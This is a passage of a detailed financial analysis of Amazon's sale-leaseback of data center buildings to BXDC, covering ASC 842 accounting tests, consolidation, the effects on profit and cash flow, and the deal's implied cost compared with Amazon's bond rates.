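To record a sale, Amazon needs a valid contract and must transfer control of the buildings to the ventures, assuming it does not control the ventures themselves. The usual signs of a transfer are that the buyer has paid, holds legal title and bears the risk that the property loses value. All three should be true of the ventures at closing. The leaseback does not by itself prevent Amazon from recording a sale, even though Amazon stays in the buildings.

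A sale and leaseback does not count as a sale in the accounts if the leaseback is a finance lease, which resembles buying the asset on credit. Suppose a company sells a warehouse that will last 40 years and rents it back for 38 of them. The buyer has the title, but the seller has given up little because it will use the building for almost its whole life. An operating lease leaves most of the asset's value with the owner, so a deal with an operating leaseback can count as a sale.

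A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five tests.

| A lease is a finance lease if | Amazon's lease, with a 12-year term |
|---|---|
| The tenant gets ownership when the lease ends | BXDC discloses no such term |
| The tenant has an option to buy and is reasonably certain to use it | BXDC discloses no such option |
| The term covers the major part of the building's remaining life, customarily 75% | 12 of about 40 years, or 30% |
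| The present value of the rent, plus any residual value the tenant guarantees, is substantially all of the building's value, customarily 90% | About 71% |
| The building is so specialized that the owner will have no other use for it | Other hyperscalers could use a powered shell |

(Percentages are own arithmetic.)

An option to buy the buildings back can also prevent the deal from counting as a sale, even if Amazon is unlikely to use it. Under ASC 842, a deal with such an option counts as a sale only if the option's price is the market value on the day the seller uses it and near-identical assets are readily available elsewhere. A sale and leaseback of a standard delivery truck can meet both conditions. Real estate almost never meets the second, because no two buildings stand on the same land. If Amazon could buy back the Mississippi campus in 2038, even at market value, the transfer of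 that campus would normally not count as a sale. A right of first offer ordinarily does not cause this problem, since Amazon could not use it to force BXDC to sell.

When a transaction does not pass, accountants call it a "failed sale". The buyer still pays and gets the legal title, but the company that sold the $100 million warehouse keeps it on its balance sheet, continues to depreciate it, and records a $100 million liability. It then divides each rent payment into interest and repayment. The buyer records a loan instead of a building. That would be awkward for BXDC, which would have spent nearly all of its IPO money on its first data centers but would have to report them as a loan.

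The seller can't report a larger profit by inflating the price. In the earlier example, Amazon asks for $6.0 billion and offers a higher rent to match. If the buildings are worth $5.0 billion, Amazon has to treat the extra $1.0 billion as borrowing. If the price is below market value, Amazon treats the shortfall as prepaid rent. The 7.0% cap rate was somewhat higher than in other recent deals, so Amazon might have to make a small adjustment for prepaid rent, but a price negotiated by two large, independent companies is usually good evidence of market value.

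### The present-value test

Amazon's lease could most easily fail the 90% test, which compares the value of the buildings with the present value of the rent, or what the future payments are worth today. At a discount rate of 5%, the $350 million that AWS owes at the end of the first year is worth $333 million today, and the $472 million it owes at the end of year 12 is worth $263 million.

With a first payment R, yearly increases g, a discount rate d and n yearly payments in arrears, the present value is:

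PV = R ÷ (d − g) × [1 − ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + d))ⁿ]

Here R is $350 million, g is 2.75% and d is 5%. The table assumes that rent keeps rising at 2.75% through any renewals.

| Lease term that Amazon counts | Present value of rent | Share of the $5.0 billion value | Share of a 40-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | $3.6 billion | 71% | 30% |
| 22 years (one renewal) | $5.9 billion | 118% | 55% |
| 32 years (both renewals) | $7.8 billion | 156% | 80% |

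(All figures are own arithmetic.)

The present value of the rent can be more than the buildings are worth because the first year's rent is already 7% of the price, and the calculation discounts the rent at only 5%. The discount rate is lower because lending to Amazon is safer than investing in the buildings. A longer lease increases the present value of the rent.

The result for 12 years holds up under other assumptions. Amazon reports an average discount rate of 3.7% on its operating leases at the end of 2025, and at that rate the share is 77%, but the average includes older leases from years when interest rates were lower. A rate near 5% looks more realistic for a new lease, since the bonds Amazon sold in November 2025 cost it between 3.99% and 5.62%, depending on maturity. At 6%, the share is 67%. If AWS paid each year's rent in advance, the share at 5% would be 75%. The discount rate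 would have to fall to about 1.3% before 12 years of rent reached 90% (own arithmetic).

The opposite result for 22 years is just as firm. Amazon would need a discount rate of nearly 8% to get below 90%, which would be hard to justify for a company with an AA credit rating. A cheaper renewal would get it below 90% only if rent in years 13 to 22 were less than about 40% of the scheduled amount (own arithmetic).

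With these rents and a 5% discount rate, the longest lease that stays below 90% is 15 years (own arithmetic). Many hyperscale leases run 15 to 20 years, and most terms in that range would have put the sale at risk. This may be partly why Amazon signed for only 12 years, though neither company has said so.

As the buyer, BXDC has to run a similar test, using the rate of return built into the lease instead of Amazon's borrowing rate. If the buildings are still worth $5.0 billion when the lease ends, that return is about 8% a year, and at that rate the rent comes to only 60% of their value (own arithmetic). BXDC's test is therefore unlikely to cause a problem unless the renewals are counted.

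Amazon applies the tests to each lease separately. The 12-year lease term is a weighted average, and a campus with a 16-year lease could fail while the other passed. Amazon would then keep the failing campus's buildings on its balance sheet and remove the other's.

### Whether Amazon is "reasonably certain" to renew

The deal counts as a sale only if the lease term excludes both renewals. Under ASC 842, the lease term is the period the tenant cannot cancel, plus any renewal it is "reasonably certain" to use. The standard sets no percentage for this, but the threshold is high, and a renewal that is merely more likely than not does not meet it. Amazon applies the same rule to options to extend, end or buy out a lease.

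Amazon has to judge this when the lease starts, about 12 years before the first renewal. Its accountants would look at whether the renewal rent is a bargain, how much AWS would lose by leaving, how important the sites are to its business, and how easily it could find others.

AWS's equipment is the best argument for counting a renewal as part of the lease term. If AWS moved out, it would have to leave its permanent improvements behind, and these could cost more than the building shells, as in Blackstone's older Northern Virginia portfolio.

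The test, however, depends on how much the equipment will be worth in 2038. Amazon depreciates servers over five to six years and "heavy equipment", which includes the infrastructure of its data centers, over 10 to 13 years. Equipment that AWS installs in 2026 will therefore have little or no value left in its accounts when the first term ends. With the longest life of 13 years, one thirteenth of the cost would remain, or about 8% (own arithmetic). AWS may well have to replace much of the equipment around then, which makes 2038 a fairly natural time to leave.

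The weakness of this argument is that AWS will not install everything at once. If it replaces the generators in 2034, the new ones will have most of their life left in 2038. Amazon has to reconsider the lease term after a significant event within its control, which could include a large refit. It might then have to count the first renewal and add ten more years of rent to its liabilities. That would not normally undo a sale it had properly recorded years earlier.

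The renewal rent, which BXDC did not disclose in its 8-K, could decide whether Amazon can treat the deal as a sale. If Amazon could renew at a fixed rent far below the likely market rent, its accountants would struggle to argue that it might leave. A market rent would give AWS much less reason to stay. A low fixed rent would therefore be best for Amazon commercially but would make the deal harder to treat as a sale.

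Amazon can probably leave the renewals out of the lease term. It has data centers in many places, nobody knows what kind of building its chips will need in 12 years, and the lease contains no known bargain. A 22-year term would also exceed the one to 20 years that Amazon gives as the usual range for its property leases. The decision depends on Amazon's judgment of its own intentions, which its auditor then reviews, and another company with the same lease could reasonably decide differently.

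Amazon also has to use the same lease term when it accounts for leasehold improvements, which are additions a tenant makes to a rented building. It spreads their cost over their useful life or the lease term, whichever is shorter. If it counts only 12 years for the lease, it cannot spread the cost of improvements to the same buildings over 20 years.

### Who consolidates the ventures

When a parent consolidates a company, it includes all the company's assets, debts and income in its own accounts and shows the outside owners' share on a separate line. BXDC would normally consolidate these ventures because it owns 75.1% of each and manages them. Its balance sheet would then include all $5.0 billion of buildings, all $2.5 billion of mortgages, and a line of about $0.6 billion for Amazon's share.

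A majority stake does not always determine which company must consolidate another. Special rules cover a "variable interest entity", which is a company whose voting shares are a poor guide to who controls it. For example, its owners may have put in too little money to absorb its likely losses, or the other partners may be unable to remove the one who manages it. The entity's "primary beneficiary" must consolidate it. This is the company that both directs the activities that most affect the entity's results and could gain or lose a significant amount from them. BXDC appears to meet both conditions.

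Amazon already consolidates certain variable interest entities in India and others that support its healthcare and video businesses, because it is their primary beneficiary. It also has investments in variable interest entities that it does not consolidate.

Amazon's approval rights over the ventures' "major" and "fundamental" decisions could affect whether BXDC consolidates the ventures. A veto over selling the buildings or filing for bankruptcy only protects a minority owner's investment and would not prevent consolidation. But if Amazon had a share in running the business, such as a right to approve the yearly budget or choose the manager, BXDC might be unable to consolidate the ventures despite its 75.1% stake, and possibly neither company would.

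Amazon would consolidate the ventures itself if it were their primary beneficiary. It could be if it controlled the decisions that most affect the owners and also had a large exposure to the buildings' value. Because AWS runs the sites and pays their costs, those decisions are probably the ones about refinancing the mortgages, selling the buildings and finding a new tenant. The exposure might come from an option to buy at a fixed price, or from a residual value guarantee like the one Meta gave for its Hyperion data center. BXDC discloses neither in its 8-K.

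### The balance sheet before and after

The table compares the three possible outcomes with Amazon's position before the sale. It assumes that the buildings are in Amazon's accounts at $5.0 billion, and it leaves out tax and transaction costs.

| $ billion | Before | The sale counts | The sale fails | Amazon consolidates the ventures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Cash | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
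| Stake in the ventures | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Lease asset (the right to use the buildings) | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total assets** | **5.0** | **8.6** | **9.4** | **9.4** |
| Lease liability | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Financing liability | 0 | 0 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Mortgages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| BXDC's share of the ventures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |
| **Left for Amazon's shareholders** | **5.0** | **5.0** | **5.0** | **5.0** |

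(All figures are own arithmetic.)

If the deal qualifies as a sale for accounting purposes, Amazon would remove the buildings from its balance sheet but record a $3.6 billion lease liability, which is the present value of the rent it is committed to pay. Before ASC 842, a company could keep an operating lease off its balance sheet and disclose it only in the notes.

Even so, the liability is about $0.8 billion smaller than the cash Amazon receives, because it covers only 12 years of rent. BXDC and its lenders are also paying for what the buildings will be worth in 2038, and Amazon owes them nothing for that part. In a failed sale, Amazon records the whole $4.4 billion as a liability, much as if it had taken out a loan.

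Neither amount would stand out. At the end of 2025, Amazon had lease liabilities of $101.5 billion, 88% of them from operating leases, and the new lease would add about 3.5% to the total. A failed sale would be easier to notice. It would probably go under "financing obligations", which arise when Amazon controls a building that someone else has constructed for it. These came to about $8.2 billion, so another $4.4 billion would increase them by more than half. Amazon's investments in companies that it influences but does not control had a book value of only $659 million, so the $0.6 billion stake in the ventures would nearly double them (own arithmetic).

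The biggest unknown in the table is the cost of the buildings, which Amazon has not disclosed. The $5.0 billion is only the value agreed for the sale. If the buildings cost $4.0 billion and the deal qualified as a sale for accounting purposes, Amazon would record a pre-tax profit of about $1.0 billion all at once. If the deal did not qualify, Amazon would keep the buildings on its books at $4.0 billion and record no profit. A gain of $1.0 billion would equal 3.6% of the $28.1 billion in operating income that Amazon reported for the third quarter of 2026 (own arithmetic).

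For a failed sale, the table subtracts Amazon's stake in the ventures from the debt, because Amazon would partly be lending to itself. Amazon might instead report a $5.0 billion liability and a separate $0.6 billion investment, for the same net amount.

If the deal closes after 31 December, none of these columns will apply to the 2026 accounts. The buildings would still be on Amazon's balance sheet, possibly under a separate heading for assets held for sale. The rent might appear only in the note where Amazon discloses payments on leases that have not yet started, which totaled $96.4 billion at the end of 2025.

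### The effect on profit

Amazon depreciates buildings it owns over 40 years, or over their remaining life if that is shorter. Over 40 years, depreciation on $5.0 billion would be $125 million a year. The true figure is probably lower, because companies do not depreciate land. If land made up a tenth of the value, depreciation would be about $113 million a year (own arithmetic).

If the deal counts as a sale, Amazon records rent instead. It spreads the cost of an operating lease evenly, so it records about $408 million a year, which is the $4.9 billion total divided by 12 years. That is $58 million more than the first year's cash rent. From year 7 the cash rent is higher than the expense, and the accumulated difference gradually shrinks (own arithmetic).

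| $ million, first year | No deal | The sale counts | The sale fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent expense | 0 | 408 | 0 |
| Depreciation | 125 | 0 | 125 |
| **Cost within operating income** | **125** | **408** | **125** |
| Interest expense, below operating income | 0 | 0 | 220 to 350 |
| Share of the ventures' profit, below operating income | 0 | +33 | 0 |

(All figures are own arithmetic.)

A successful sale therefore reduces Amazon's yearly operating income by about $283 million. Most of the difference comes from financing costs. Rent covers the landlord's interest and profit as well as depreciation of the building, and under an operating lease the tenant records all of it as an operating cost. An owner that borrows deducts the interest after calculating operating income. The reduction would be about 0.6% of the $45.6 billion in operating income that Amazon reported for AWS in 2025, and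 a smaller share of AWS's operating income in 2026.

Amazon would get some of the rent back through its 24.9% share of the ventures' profit. The ventures would have about $408 million of rental income, $125 million of depreciation and, at an assumed interest rate of 6%, $150 million of interest. That leaves a profit of $133 million, of which Amazon's share is about $33 million. Amazon would report this amount below operating income, as its share of the results of companies it does not control.

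If a buyback option had caused the sale to fail, ASC 842 would have required Amazon to use an interest rate high enough to keep its liability from ending up below the value of the buildings in its accounts. At 5%, Amazon would record $220 million of interest on $4.4 billion in the first year. If the lease term were still 12 years, the rent would reduce the liability to about $1.5 billion by the end of the lease, while the buildings would still be in the accounts at $3.5 billion. Amazon would then have to record a loss of $2.0 billion if it gave up the buildings. Avoiding that loss would require a rate of about 8%, which makes the first year's interest about $350 million (own arithmetic).

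The total first-year expense in a failed sale is about $475 million, compared with $408 million of rent in a successful one. Operating income is still higher in a failed sale because it excludes interest, but Amazon also reports more liabilities.

A fair comparison of cost has to include whatever Amazon earns or saves with the $4.4 billion, which the table leaves out. If Amazon would otherwise have borrowed the money, for example, the deal saves it interest that the "no deal" column does not show.

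### The effect on free cash flow

Free cash flow is roughly the cash that a company's business generates after it has paid for buildings and equipment, but companies are free to define it. Amazon starts with its operating cash flow and subtracts "Purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives". Money from selling property reduces the amount subtracted, so a successful sale would raise Amazon's reported free cash flow by about $4.4 billion.

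Amazon reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the 12 months to September 2026, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier. If the sale had closed in that period, free cash flow would have been about minus $38.0 billion (own calculation), an outflow about a tenth smaller.

In a quarterly report, Amazon (2026) listed $3.7 billion in total proceeds from property sales and incentives for the 12 months to March 2026. This deal alone would bring in more. It would also reduce Amazon's reported spending on new assets, because Amazon subtracts such proceeds from its "cash capital expenditures", which were $128.3 billion for 2025. If Amazon's forecast of about $220 billion for 2026 uses the same definition, the sale would lower the reported total by about 2%, although Amazon would have built just as much.

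A failed sale would add nothing to free cash flow, because Amazon would report the $4.4 billion as borrowing. After a successful sale, the full rent would reduce operating cash flow, and therefore free cash flow, every year, whereas after a failed sale only the interest part would. Amazon reports repayments of financing obligations separately and does not subtract them from free cash flow.

The boost from a successful sale is therefore temporary. Amazon gets $4.4 billion at closing, but by year 11 it will have paid more than that in rent (own arithmetic). Its share of the ventures' payouts would delay that point past the end of the 12-year term. To measure the cash Amazon's business produced in 2026, an analyst should subtract the sale proceeds. Amazon warns that free cash flow is an incomplete measure, partly because its mix of cash purchases and other financing can change.

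## What the deal costs Amazon compared with borrowing

Amazon could have raised the money by selling bonds and kept all of the buildings. The 7.0% cap rate isn't directly comparable with a bond's interest rate because it covers only the first year's rent. The rent rises by 2.75% a year, and Amazon also gives up most of what the buildings will be worth in 2038.

Suppose the warehouse in the earlier example, sold for $100 million and rented back at $7 million a year, is worth $103 million a year later. If the company had borrowed instead, it would still own the building. The sale has therefore cost it $10 million, or 10%, counting the $7 million in rent and the $3 million gain it missed. If the warehouse had fallen to $95 million, the sale would have cost $2 million, or 2%, at the same rent.

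### The implied interest rate

The internal rate of return (IRR) extends this calculation to payments spread over many years. It is the interest rate at which everything Amazon gives up later is worth, in today's money, exactly what it receives at closing. For the whole portfolio, in millions of dollars, it is the r that solves:

5,000 = L₁ ÷ (1 + r) + L₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + L₁₂ ÷ (1 + r)¹² + V ÷ (1 + r)¹²

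If the buildings are worth $5.0 billion after 12 years, then at a discount rate of 8% the 12 yearly rent payments are worth about $3.0 billion today and the buildings about $2.0 billion. Together these equal the sale price, so the deal costs Amazon about 8% a year.

The table assumes that Amazon sells the whole portfolio for $5.0 billion and that AWS pays $350 million at the end of the first year and 2.75% more each year after that. It leaves out taxes and transaction costs.

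| Value of the buildings after 12 years | What could produce that value | Implied cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $6.9 billion | A buyer pays a 7% cap rate on the next year's scheduled rent of $485 million | 9.75% |
| $5.0 billion | Rent falls back to $350 million, at a 7% cap rate | about 8% |
| $2.5 billion | Rent falls to $175 million, at a 7% cap rate | about 4.9% |
| Nothing | AWS leaves and nobody else wants the sites | about −0.3% |

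(All figures are own arithmetic.)

In the top row, the cap rate stays the same, so the value of the buildings grows as fast as the rent. The cost is then the 7% starting rent plus 2.75% growth. This forecast is generous because it assumes a buyer in 2038 will value 12-year-old shells as highly as BXDC values new ones.

It could be higher, though. The Virginia data centers in Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Digital Realty on Its Purchase of Blackstone Interest* (2026) were valued at a cap rate of just over 6.5%. At 6.5%, Amazon's buildings would sell for about $7.5 billion in 2038, and the implied cost would be 10.2% (own arithmetic). Virginia is a stronger market than Mississippi, so that price would be a very good outcome for the owners.

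The bottom row is a limiting case, not a forecast, because the land would be worth something even if the buildings were worthless. The cost in that row is slightly negative because 12 years of rent total $4.9 billion, a little less than the sale price.

Tenants usually pay rent monthly in advance rather than once a year in arrears. If AWS does too, the cost in the $5.0 billion case rises by about 0.3 percentage points. Transaction costs of $50 million would add another 0.1 points if Amazon bore them (own arithmetic).

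### What Amazon pays on its bonds

Amazon has sold long-dated bonds three times since November 2025, at a higher rate each time. Davis Polk, the law firm that advised the underwriters, lists the terms in *Amazon.com $15 billion notes offering*, *Amazon.com $37 billion notes offering* and *Amazon.com $25 billion notes offering*.

| Approximate maturity | November 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
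| 10 years | 4.650% | 4.875% | 5.300% |
| 20 years | none sold | 5.650% | 6.000% |
| 30 years | 5.450% | 5.800% | 6.100% |
| 40 years | 5.550% | 5.950% | 6.250% |

These are coupons, the yearly interest as a share of the bond's face value. They are close to Amazon's total borrowing cost because new bonds normally sell for almost exactly face value.

Amazon had a harder time selling bonds in July than in March. Gerut (2026), in *Amazon’s $25 billion ‘surprise’ bond sale dangled extra yield*, reports that Amazon offered an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points on its longest bonds. Investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on sale, compared with 3.2 times in March. Amazon could still borrow as much as it wanted, so it did not need BXDC to raise $4.4 billion.

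Rates rose again before the deal. The US government paid 5.12% on 10-year debt on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.20 point over the week* (2026). Companies pay more to borrow than the government does, so Amazon could hardly have sold a 12-year bond at 5% that day.

Amazon's year-old spread over Treasury yields gives a first estimate of what it would have paid to borrow. Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.152% This Week* (2026) implies a Treasury yield of about 4.15% in mid-November 2025, when Amazon paid 4.65%. Adding the same half point to a Treasury yield of 5.12% gives about 5.6%. The same method, applied to the figures in Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Rises to 5.480% This Week* (2026), gives about 6.2% for 30-year debt (own arithmetic).

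Both estimates may be low. Four days before the announcement, Daily Chartbook's *Credit spreads on hyperscalers and big chip companies have blown out* (2026) pointed to a sharp rise in how much more these companies pay to borrow than the government does. But the 10-year government rate fell to 4.92% within a week of the announcement. A reasonable working figure for Amazon's rate is 6%, give or take perhaps half a point.

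At 6%, a lease can run up to 17 years instead of 15 and stay below the 90% line in Amazon's lease accounting (own arithmetic), so the sale should pass that test a little more easily.

Amazon has since borrowed at a far lower headline rate. Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale* reports that on 1 December Amazon set an interest rate of 0.75% on bonds due in January 2030. Investors accepted such a low rate because they can exchange the bonds for Amazon shares at about $341 each, 30% above that day's price. Amazon is also spending about $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit the dilution of existing shareholders. If that counts as a financing cost, the rate is about 4.5% (own arithmetic). Even that rate is a poor guide to the cost of a 12-year bond, because it is for three-year borrowing and reflects investors' chance to profit from Amazon's shares.

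### The break-even value

Suppose Amazon borrows $5.0 billion at 6% and pays its lenders each year what it would have paid BXDC's ventures in rent. In the first year, $300 million of the $350 million payment is interest, and the other $50 million reduces the debt. After 12 years, Amazon still owes about $3.3 billion but owns the buildings, whereas if it had sold them it would have neither the debt nor the buildings.

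Borrowing is therefore cheaper than the sale only if the buildings are worth more than $3.3 billion at that point. This break-even value depends heavily on the bond rate.

| Amazon's bond rate | Break-even value after 12 years | Share of the $5.0 billion price |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | $2.6 billion | 52% |
| 5.6% | $3.0 billion | 60% |
| 6.0% | $3.3 billion | 66% |
| 6.5% | $3.7 billion | 74% |

(All figures are own arithmetic.)

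As a rough comparison, if the buildings were worth $3.5 billion after 12 years, as Amazon's own depreciation implies, the sale would cost about 6.25% a year, almost the same as the bond (own arithmetic). But depreciation is an accounting convention rather than a forecast, and well-located property often loses value more slowly or gains it.

A value of $3.5 billion to $5.0 billion seems a fair central range for new shells with large grid connections. That puts Amazon's cost at roughly 6.25% to 8%, or up to two points more than a bond. This value range is a judgment, because nobody has yet seen how the market prices a 12-year-old building designed for AI computing at this scale. Global Data Center Hub's point about power contracts also matters, because a site without its electricity supply could easily be worth less than the break-even value.

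If the buildings are worth $5.0 billion in 2038, Amazon will be $1.7 billion worse off than if it had borrowed at 6%, or about $0.8 billion in today's money. If they are worth $2.5 billion, it will be $0.8 billion better off, or about $0.4 billion in today's money (own arithmetic).

### The effect of Amazon's 24.9% stake

Amazon's remaining 24.9% stake makes the deal smaller without changing its rate. Before counting the mortgages, Amazon sells 75.1% of the buildings for 75.1% of the price and gives up the same share of the rent and later value. If the buildings reach $6.9 billion in value, Amazon gives up $5.2 billion and keeps $1.7 billion (own arithmetic).

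The mortgages change the rate because part of the $4.4 billion Amazon receives is really borrowing against its own share of the buildings. The table assumes that the ventures pay 6% interest on $2.5 billion for 12 years, repay no principal until the end, and have no other costs.

| Value of the buildings after 12 years | Value of Amazon's stake, after the mortgages | Amazon's implied cost per year |
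|---|---|---|
| $6.9 billion | $1.1 billion | 9.3% |
| $5.0 billion | $0.6 billion | 7.7% |
| $2.5 billion | Nothing | 5.1% |
| Nothing | Nothing | −0.9% |

(All figures are own arithmetic.)

The cost moves toward 6% in the first three rows because about a seventh of Amazon's cash comes from its share of the mortgages. In the last row, the cost falls further below zero because the loans are non-recourse, and Amazon would never have to repay its share if the buildings became worthless.

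### Why Amazon might pay more than a bond would cost

Amazon pays more than it would to borrow because the investors take on the risk of what the buildings will be worth. An investor who wants only Amazon's promise to pay can buy an Amazon bond yielding about 6%. Buying the buildings makes sense only if the investor expects them to be worth more than $3.3 billion in 2038, and probably a good deal more, since they could also be worth much less.

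Amazon's two renewal options can return some of the gain to it. In the earlier case, market rent in year 13 is $700 million, but the lease lets AWS renew at $485 million. At a 7% cap rate, the buildings would be worth $10.0 billion to an owner free to charge market rent, and giving up that full amount would put Amazon's cost at about 12% a year. But 20 years of below-market rent would be worth about $2.2 billion to Amazon at that point, which would lower its cost to about 10.4%. This assumes that both rents rise by 2.75% a year and discounts the savings at 9.75% (own arithmetic).

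Economists worked out the basic relationship between leasing and buying in the 1970s. Merton Miller and Charles Upton, in *Leasing, Buying, and the Cost of Capital Services* (1976), showed that in a competitive market without taxes or other frictions, a company should be indifferent between the two. A landlord's rent has to cover the return that investors require plus the value the asset is expected to lose:

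Rent ÷ price = required return + expected yearly loss of value

With a starting rent of 7%, an investor who expects the buildings to lose 1% of their value a year expects to earn about 6%, no more than on Amazon's bonds, while one who expects them to gain 1% a year expects about 8%. The high cost in the top rows of the tables is not evidence of a bad deal, because Amazon would have had to bear the same risk to earn that gain by keeping the buildings. Amazon overpays only if investors get more than a fair return for that risk. The 7.0% cap rate was somewhat above those in other recent deals, so Amazon may be overpaying a little.

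### Taxes and bankruptcy

Taxes can break the tie. Stewart Myers, David Dill and Alberto Bautista, in *Valuation of Financial Lease Contracts* (1976), treated a lease as a replacement for debt and compared it with a loan that has the same after-tax payments. With the buildings' later value added, the gain to the tenant from selling and leasing back is:

Gain = P − Σ [(1 − T)Lₜ + T × Dₜ] ÷ [1 + (1 − T)r]ᵗ − W ÷ [1 + (1 − T)r]ⁿ

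P is the price, T the tax rate, L the rent, D the depreciation that the tenant can no longer deduct, r the tenant's borrowing rate, and W the after-tax value of the buildings after n years.

Amazon can deduct rent, as it could have deducted interest on a bond. By selling, it gives up the deductions for depreciation, which US tax law spreads over 39 years for most commercial buildings. At the 21% federal tax rate and a 6% bond rate, the break-even value is still about $3.3 billion, because tax reduces the cost of rent and interest in nearly the same proportion. This calculation assumes the buildings' value for tax purposes is $5.0 billion and ignores land and state taxes (own arithmetic).

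A lower tax value would make the sale less attractive. If Amazon had spent only $4.0 billion on the buildings, or had only that much left to deduct, selling the whole portfolio would create a taxable gain of $1.0 billion and a federal tax bill of up to $210 million. Keeping the buildings would postpone that bill, perhaps for decades. Amazon's stake should reduce the bill somewhat, because the company is not selling everything.

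BXDC's tax status as a REIT helps lower Amazon's cost, because BXDC can accept a lower rent than a taxed landlord who wants the same return. The two sides share that saving through the price, and there is no way to tell how much of it Amazon received.

Clifford Smith and Lee Wakeman argued in *Determinants of Corporate Leasing Policy* (1985) that taxes alone cannot explain which assets companies lease. Leasing works better when the tenant needs an asset for only part of its life, when other companies can use it, and when its value does not depend much on how carefully the tenant treats it. Amazon's lease meets the first condition because it covers 12 years of the asset's roughly 40-year life, and powered shells roughly meet the second. The third is less certain because AWS is responsible for upkeep. If it planned to leave in 2038, it would have little reason to spend heavily on repairs in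 2037, although its stake gives it some.

A landlord can usually recover property from a bankrupt tenant more easily than a secured lender can seize collateral. In *Leasing, Ability to Repossess, and Debt Capacity* (2009), Andrea Eisfeldt and Adriano Rampini argue that a landlord can therefore provide more finance against the same asset, which is most valuable to companies that struggle to borrow. They found that such companies do lease more of their equipment and buildings. This explanation does not fit Amazon well, which has an AA rating and sold $25 billion of bonds in one day in July. Smith and Wakeman's account, which emphasizes who should own an asset after the tenant has finished with it, fits this deal better.

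### How share prices have reacted to sale-leasebacks

Researchers have also tested whether these deals help sellers by measuring how sellers' shares move when a deal is announced, after adjusting for the movement of the whole market. *Corporate Sale-and-Leasebacks and Shareholder Wealth* (1990), by Myron Slovin, Marie Sushka and John Polonchek, examined about 50 US deals from the 1970s and 1980s. It found that sellers' shares gained about 0.85% on average over two days, and attributed the gain to lower expected taxes for the two sides combined. *Corporate Real Estate Sale and Leaseback Effect* (2008), by Tiina Grönlund, Antti Louko and Mika Vaihekoski, found gains for European sellers too.

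The findings suggest that shareholders have tended to welcome sale-leasebacks, but provide only weak evidence of the reasons. A sale can show investors that a company's property is worth more than they thought, or bring in cash that a struggling company badly needs. Tax rules have also changed since the American deals, and companies in both studies could keep many leases off their balance sheets.

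The average gain of 0.85% cannot apply to Amazon in any case, because it would be worth about $24 billion, nearly five times the value of the whole portfolio. This assumes that Amazon is worth roughly $2.8 trillion, based on about 10.7 billion shares and the price of about $262 on 1 December implied by the terms of its convertible bonds. Even if the buildings reached $6.9 billion in 2038, the sale would cost Amazon only about $1.8 billion more in today's money than a 6% bond, or less than 0.1% of its market value (own arithmetic). Amazon's shares often move by more than that in a few minutes, so investors cannot tell from the change in share price after the announcement whether Amazon got a good price for the buildings.

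## Why Amazon might sell buildings it will keep using

The sale will probably cost Amazon somewhat more than a bond would have, so the company presumably had a reason other than cheaper financing. Amazon has said very little about that reason, but its accounts offer some evidence. It now spends more cash than its business brings in, though it has had little trouble raising the difference.

### Spending and cash flow

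On the third-quarter results call on 29 October, chief executive Andy Jassy kept Amazon's 2026 capex forecast at $220 billion, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). The company spent $128 billion in 2025. The forecast includes robots and satellites, but most of the money is for AWS. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reported that capex was $75.9 billion in the third quarter alone and that Amazon expects it to increase significantly in 2027.

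Amazon's operating cash flow has grown quickly, but its purchases of property and equipment have grown much faster. The figures below come from the *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release* and Amazon's results for the first, second (*Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*) and third quarters of 2026.

| $ billion, 12 months to | Operating cash flow | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
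|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

(Purchases are own arithmetic.)

Amazon's profits make its finances look stronger. Its second-quarter net income of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of pre-tax other income, mostly from its investments in the AI developer Anthropic. Those gains are largely on paper, so Amazon can't use them to buy chips unless it sells shares. Anthropic went public in November, which may make selling easier, though early shareholders usually have to wait some months after a listing.

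### Borrowing and other outside money

Amazon has covered the gap many times over. *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) describe two deals from June, and *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (Sunil, 2026) describes one from September. The table also includes the dollar bonds, the December convertible bonds, the sale to BXDC and a new loan facility.

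| Date | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Dollar bonds | $15 billion |
| March 2026 | Dollar bonds | $37 billion |
| June 2026 | Canadian dollar bonds | about $10 billion |
| June 2026 | Bank loan led by Citigroup | $17.5 billion |
| July 2026 | Dollar bonds | $25 billion |
| September 2026 | Sterling bonds | about $5.8 billion |
| October 2026 (disclosed) | Loan facility backed by hardware | up to $80 billion, from 2027 |
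| November 2026 (agreed) | Sale to BXDC | about $4.4 billion |
| December 2026 | Convertible bonds | $13 billion |

Amazon was not short of $4.4 billion in November. Its bonds and bank loan up to September totaled about $110 billion, more than two and a half times the $42.4 billion outflow (own arithmetic), though it may not have drawn the whole loan and may have used some of the money to repay older debt. It also began 2026 with $90.1 billion in cash and similar holdings, according to its first-quarter filing.

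The hardware facility is a bigger change in how Amazon raises money than the sale to BXDC. 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026) reports that Amazon can draw on it from early 2027 to the third quarter of 2028, and that the lenders will have a claim on some of the assets it buys. Amazon has not identified the assets. The article, from 31 October, also notes that Amazon, unlike some competitors, had mostly avoided funding data centers jointly with investment groups. Amazon signed the agreement with BXDC 11 days later. Its plan to lease back some of its Nvidia chips is a similar departure.

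### How much money sales like this could raise

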